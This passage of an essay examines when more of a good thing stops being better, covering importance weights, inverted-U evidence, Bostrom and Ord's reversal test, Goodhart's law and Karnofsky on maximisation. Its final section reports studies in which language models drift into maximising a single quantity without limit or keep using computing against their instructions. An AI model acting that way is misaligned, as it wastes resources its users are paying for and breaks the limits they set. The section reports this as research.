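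When people say how important something is to them, they may have a different range in mind from the analyst's. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. The students hardly changed their weights when the options changed, apparently because they already had a plausible range in mind. If so, someone who says "candour is very important to me" is describing how much it matters within the range of candour they usually meet.

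Monat thinks analysts should work with this habit instead of fighting it. He would let the buyer name a price good enough to deserve a 10 and one bad enough to deserve a 0, and then use her ordinary importance weights. He tried this on 42 students and staff with a similar set of cars, and all of them ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With swing weights and local scales, 41 still put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts those six as errors, but somebody could reasonably prefer the Cavalier, since it was $100 cheaper than the Saturn and only slightly worse on fuel economy and style.

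His participants also named very different extremes. The price they thought deserved a score of 0 ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Two people who both call price "very important" may therefore disagree a lot about how much another $1,000 matters. Similarly, two reviewers who both call candour "very important" may be thinking of different ranges of candour.

### Evidence for curves with a peak

One person rarely tries the highest levels of a good thing, but a large group will include a few people who are usually at those levels. In *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, Grant and Schwartz (2011) review evidence from across psychology that good things often help up to a point and then start to do harm, so a graph of the effect looks like an upside-down U. They suggest Aristotle's mean as a guide to happiness and success. Researchers have reported the same pattern in management.

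It is uncertain how many of these peaks are real. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) points out that social scientists test for U-shapes almost exclusively by fitting a parabola, *y* = *ax* + *bx*², and asking whether *b* differs reliably from zero. But every parabola turns somewhere, so one fitted to data that rise steeply and then flatten out can turn downward even if the data never do. In realistic simulations with *y* = log(*x*), which never falls, the usual test reported a U-shape every time. The reviewer could make this mistake with three data points. If her scores were the logarithms of her levels, a parabola through her scores at levels 1, 2 and 3 would peak at about 3.9, even though the scores would keep rising beyond that level.

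The usual test can also miss a real U-shape, however much data the researcher collects. In *Two Lines* (2018), Simonsohn proposes fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The data count as an upside-down U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. When he applied this test to data from two published psychology papers, the supposed reversal at high values was not close to significant. Two U-shapes in a third paper passed. A reader, Yair Heller, found that the new test could report a false U-shape about 20% of the time if the data were much noisier in one part of the range than in another. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

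*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) re-examines a survey of 188 creative workers who rated how much they used AI, from 1 to 7, and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The original paper reported that creativity peaked at an AI use of about 4.5. But 38% of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% rated it between 6 and 7. The fitted curve fell at the top because it had risen so steeply at the bottom. When Simonsohn dropped the workers below 2, the peak disappeared, and his own test found no significant U-shape (*p* = .81). Because so few workers used AI heavily, the survey provides little evidence about whether heavy use helps or harms creativity.

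The reviewer's public trials at levels 2, 5 and 8 were safer than inferring a fall from a curve, because they gave direct evidence that her score fell between 5 and 8.

Even a real upside-down U only shows the effects of having more of something. The decline may come from a trade-off between the benefit and some harm, so it doesn't show that people would want less if the harm were removed.

### The reversal test

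People can also be too quick to think that they are already at the peak. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In a study it cites, Californian electricity customers were offered six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep the less reliable service, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

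Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think that raising it would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Most of them would presumably think that lowering it would be bad too. If both views are right, the present level is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most levels of most quantities are not local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level happened to be one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who rejects changes in both directions has to explain why the present level is a local optimum. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

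They discuss four kinds of explanation, each of which can succeed in the right case:

- *Evolution*: natural selection may have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the human heart relative to the body. This requires that the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same, that evolution had time to find the best level, and that what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well.
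- *Transition costs*: another level may be better but not worth the trouble of reaching. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is superior.
- *Risk*: the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains.
- *Person-affecting ethics*: on some moral views, there is no general reason to create people with better lives, or to turn existing people into very different ones.

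Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these explanations succeeds for intelligence. Only the evolutionary explanation implies that the present level is best, since someone who appeals to transition costs or risk can still prefer a different level.

To deal with transition costs, they add a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep intelligence where it was, which suggests people don't think the old level was best.

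The reviewer can test her own level in the same way. Suppose she speaks at level 4 in meetings and thinks that both 3 and 5 would be worse. If she merely picked up 4 from her first boss, and every level from 0 to 10 was equally likely to become her habit, she had a one in eleven chance of landing on the best one. But if she has tried 3 and 5 and gone back to 4, her level is no coincidence. Suppose next that a chairman always repeats her remarks in softer words, so she speaks at 6 to be heard at 4. When he retires, her remarks will reach the audience at 6 unless she adjusts. If she immediately goes back to speaking at 4, she is doing what almost nobody would do with the water supply, and her belief that 4 is best looks sincere.

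Clarke (2016) argues that people can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the reversal test is useful less often than they think. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for large changes, since a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Even if someone passes the test, a distant level may be better, because the harm done by candour may stop increasing. A reviewer who fails the test at level 2 learns only that she should try level 3.

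Advice has the same limitation. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014) that advice to be more of something suits only people who have too little of it. In the meeting, following the advice "be more candid" gains 1.9 points for a reviewer at level 2 and loses about 2.5 for a reviewer at level 6. Two advisers with the same preferences can therefore give opposite advice about candour if they have different listeners in mind. Alexander adds that the people the advice doesn't suit may be the most likely to hear it, because people seek out writers who share their outlook. A blunt reviewer, for example, will enjoy essays that praise bluntness.

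### When a measure stops tracking a value

So far the reviewer has been able to observe candour directly. Often people can observe only a measure of what they value, and that measure may be reliable only in its usual range. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

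Suppose an institute judges its reviewers' candour by how many critical comments they make. A typical paper has five real flaws, and a typical reviewer makes up to five comments, each worth 1 point to the paper's author. Within this range, more comments are always better. The institute then starts to pay for each comment, and a reviewer submits 25. Five describe real flaws and 20 are trivial. Each trivial comment takes away 0.3 points because it makes the useful comments harder to find, so the review is worth 5 − 6 = −1 point to the author.

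This can happen without anyone cheating, since a conscientious reviewer who noted every misplaced comma would produce the same result. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted versions of Goodhart's law into types in 2018, and they call this type *extremal* because the measure fails at extreme values where nobody had checked it.

Goodhart's law undermines a common kind of evidence for the maximising reading without refuting the reading itself. If the director has always judged candour by counting comments, and has always found that reviews with more comments were better, her evidence covers only reviews with up to five. The institute might still be right to want ever more candour, and wrong only to think that 25 comments contain more of it than five. But aiming for about five comments would be safer than aiming for as many as possible, because the institute knows that the count works in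 that range.

### Karnofsky on the perils of maximising

Holden Karnofsky has a similar worry about doing good in general. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Karnofsky, who identifies as a member, argues in his 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. He thinks effective altruists can't be sure, because they have no reliable definition or measure of the good and disagree about what it is. Some think that the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite.

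Karnofsky would expect some effective altruists to break promises or mislead donors whenever their best guess favoured it, if they followed the idea of maximising without reservation. Even if four in five utilitarians in the movement believed that their theory supported honesty, the remaining fifth could make the community unusually deceitful. He would expect others to be bad friends, because helping a friend can be inconvenient and do little for the world at large. He thinks that effective altruists mostly avoid these problems, and he credits their moderation and good judgement rather than the idea of maximising.

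One reader replied that Karnofsky had the danger backwards, because most of the pressure on members already pushes them towards moderation. They want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid embarrassing the movement. Another suggested that more maximising might be good for some people, depending on how much they do now, which is the same point Alexander makes about advice.

Several readers thought that uncertainty offers protection, since someone who doesn't know what is good will hedge. The two curves at the start of this section support this. If the reviewer thinks the parabola and the logarithmic curve are equally likely, level 10 has an average score of 1.0 and level 4 has an average of 18.4. She can therefore strictly maximise expected value and still stay near the levels she knows. A reader who works in operations research recommended the more cautious rule of choosing the option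 with the best worst-case score under one's plausible assumptions. That rule also selects level 4, whose worst-case score of 17.4 is just above that of level 3.

But the protection depends on which possibilities she considers. A reviewer who had thought only of the logarithmic curve would feel no uncertainty and go to 10. Karnofsky worries about confident people like this, who see no reason to hedge.

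The most philosophical reply was that bad results give consequentialists a reason to change their decision procedure, but not their criterion of right action. Karnofsky anticipates this, saying that someone can believe both that honesty promotes the good and that spreading the goal "maximise the good" would make people less honest, because many would apply it badly. This seems right, and it means that the two sides disagree more about what to tell people than about what is valuable.

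Karnofsky therefore argues against *choose the most* but doesn't dispute *more is better*. He never says that there could be too much good in the world. He worries that people who try to maximise the good will in practice maximise some stand-in for it, as the institute did when it paid for comments.

### Language models that overshoot a target

In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models can stop at the right amount, using simple simulated tasks that lasted for many steps. In some tasks, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as an animal does with its temperature. In others, it had to balance several goals with diminishing returns. The models often did well for many steps and seemed to understand the task, but then drifted into ignoring the targets or increasing a single quantity without limit.

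*SimulCost* (2026) tested language models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where finer settings take more computing. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached an acceptable solution early but kept searching for the "optimal solution", although its instructions stated that every attempt added to the computing used. In other cases, a model chose much finer settings than the task needed. The experts also found the opposite mistake, in which a model accepted a solution too soon and missed one that needed less computing.

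These are failures to carry out an instruction, and newer models may not share them, so they are weak evidence about what any system values. A model that loses track of its target after many steps is more like a reviewer who forgets she has an audience than one who wants to be as blunt as possible in front of it.
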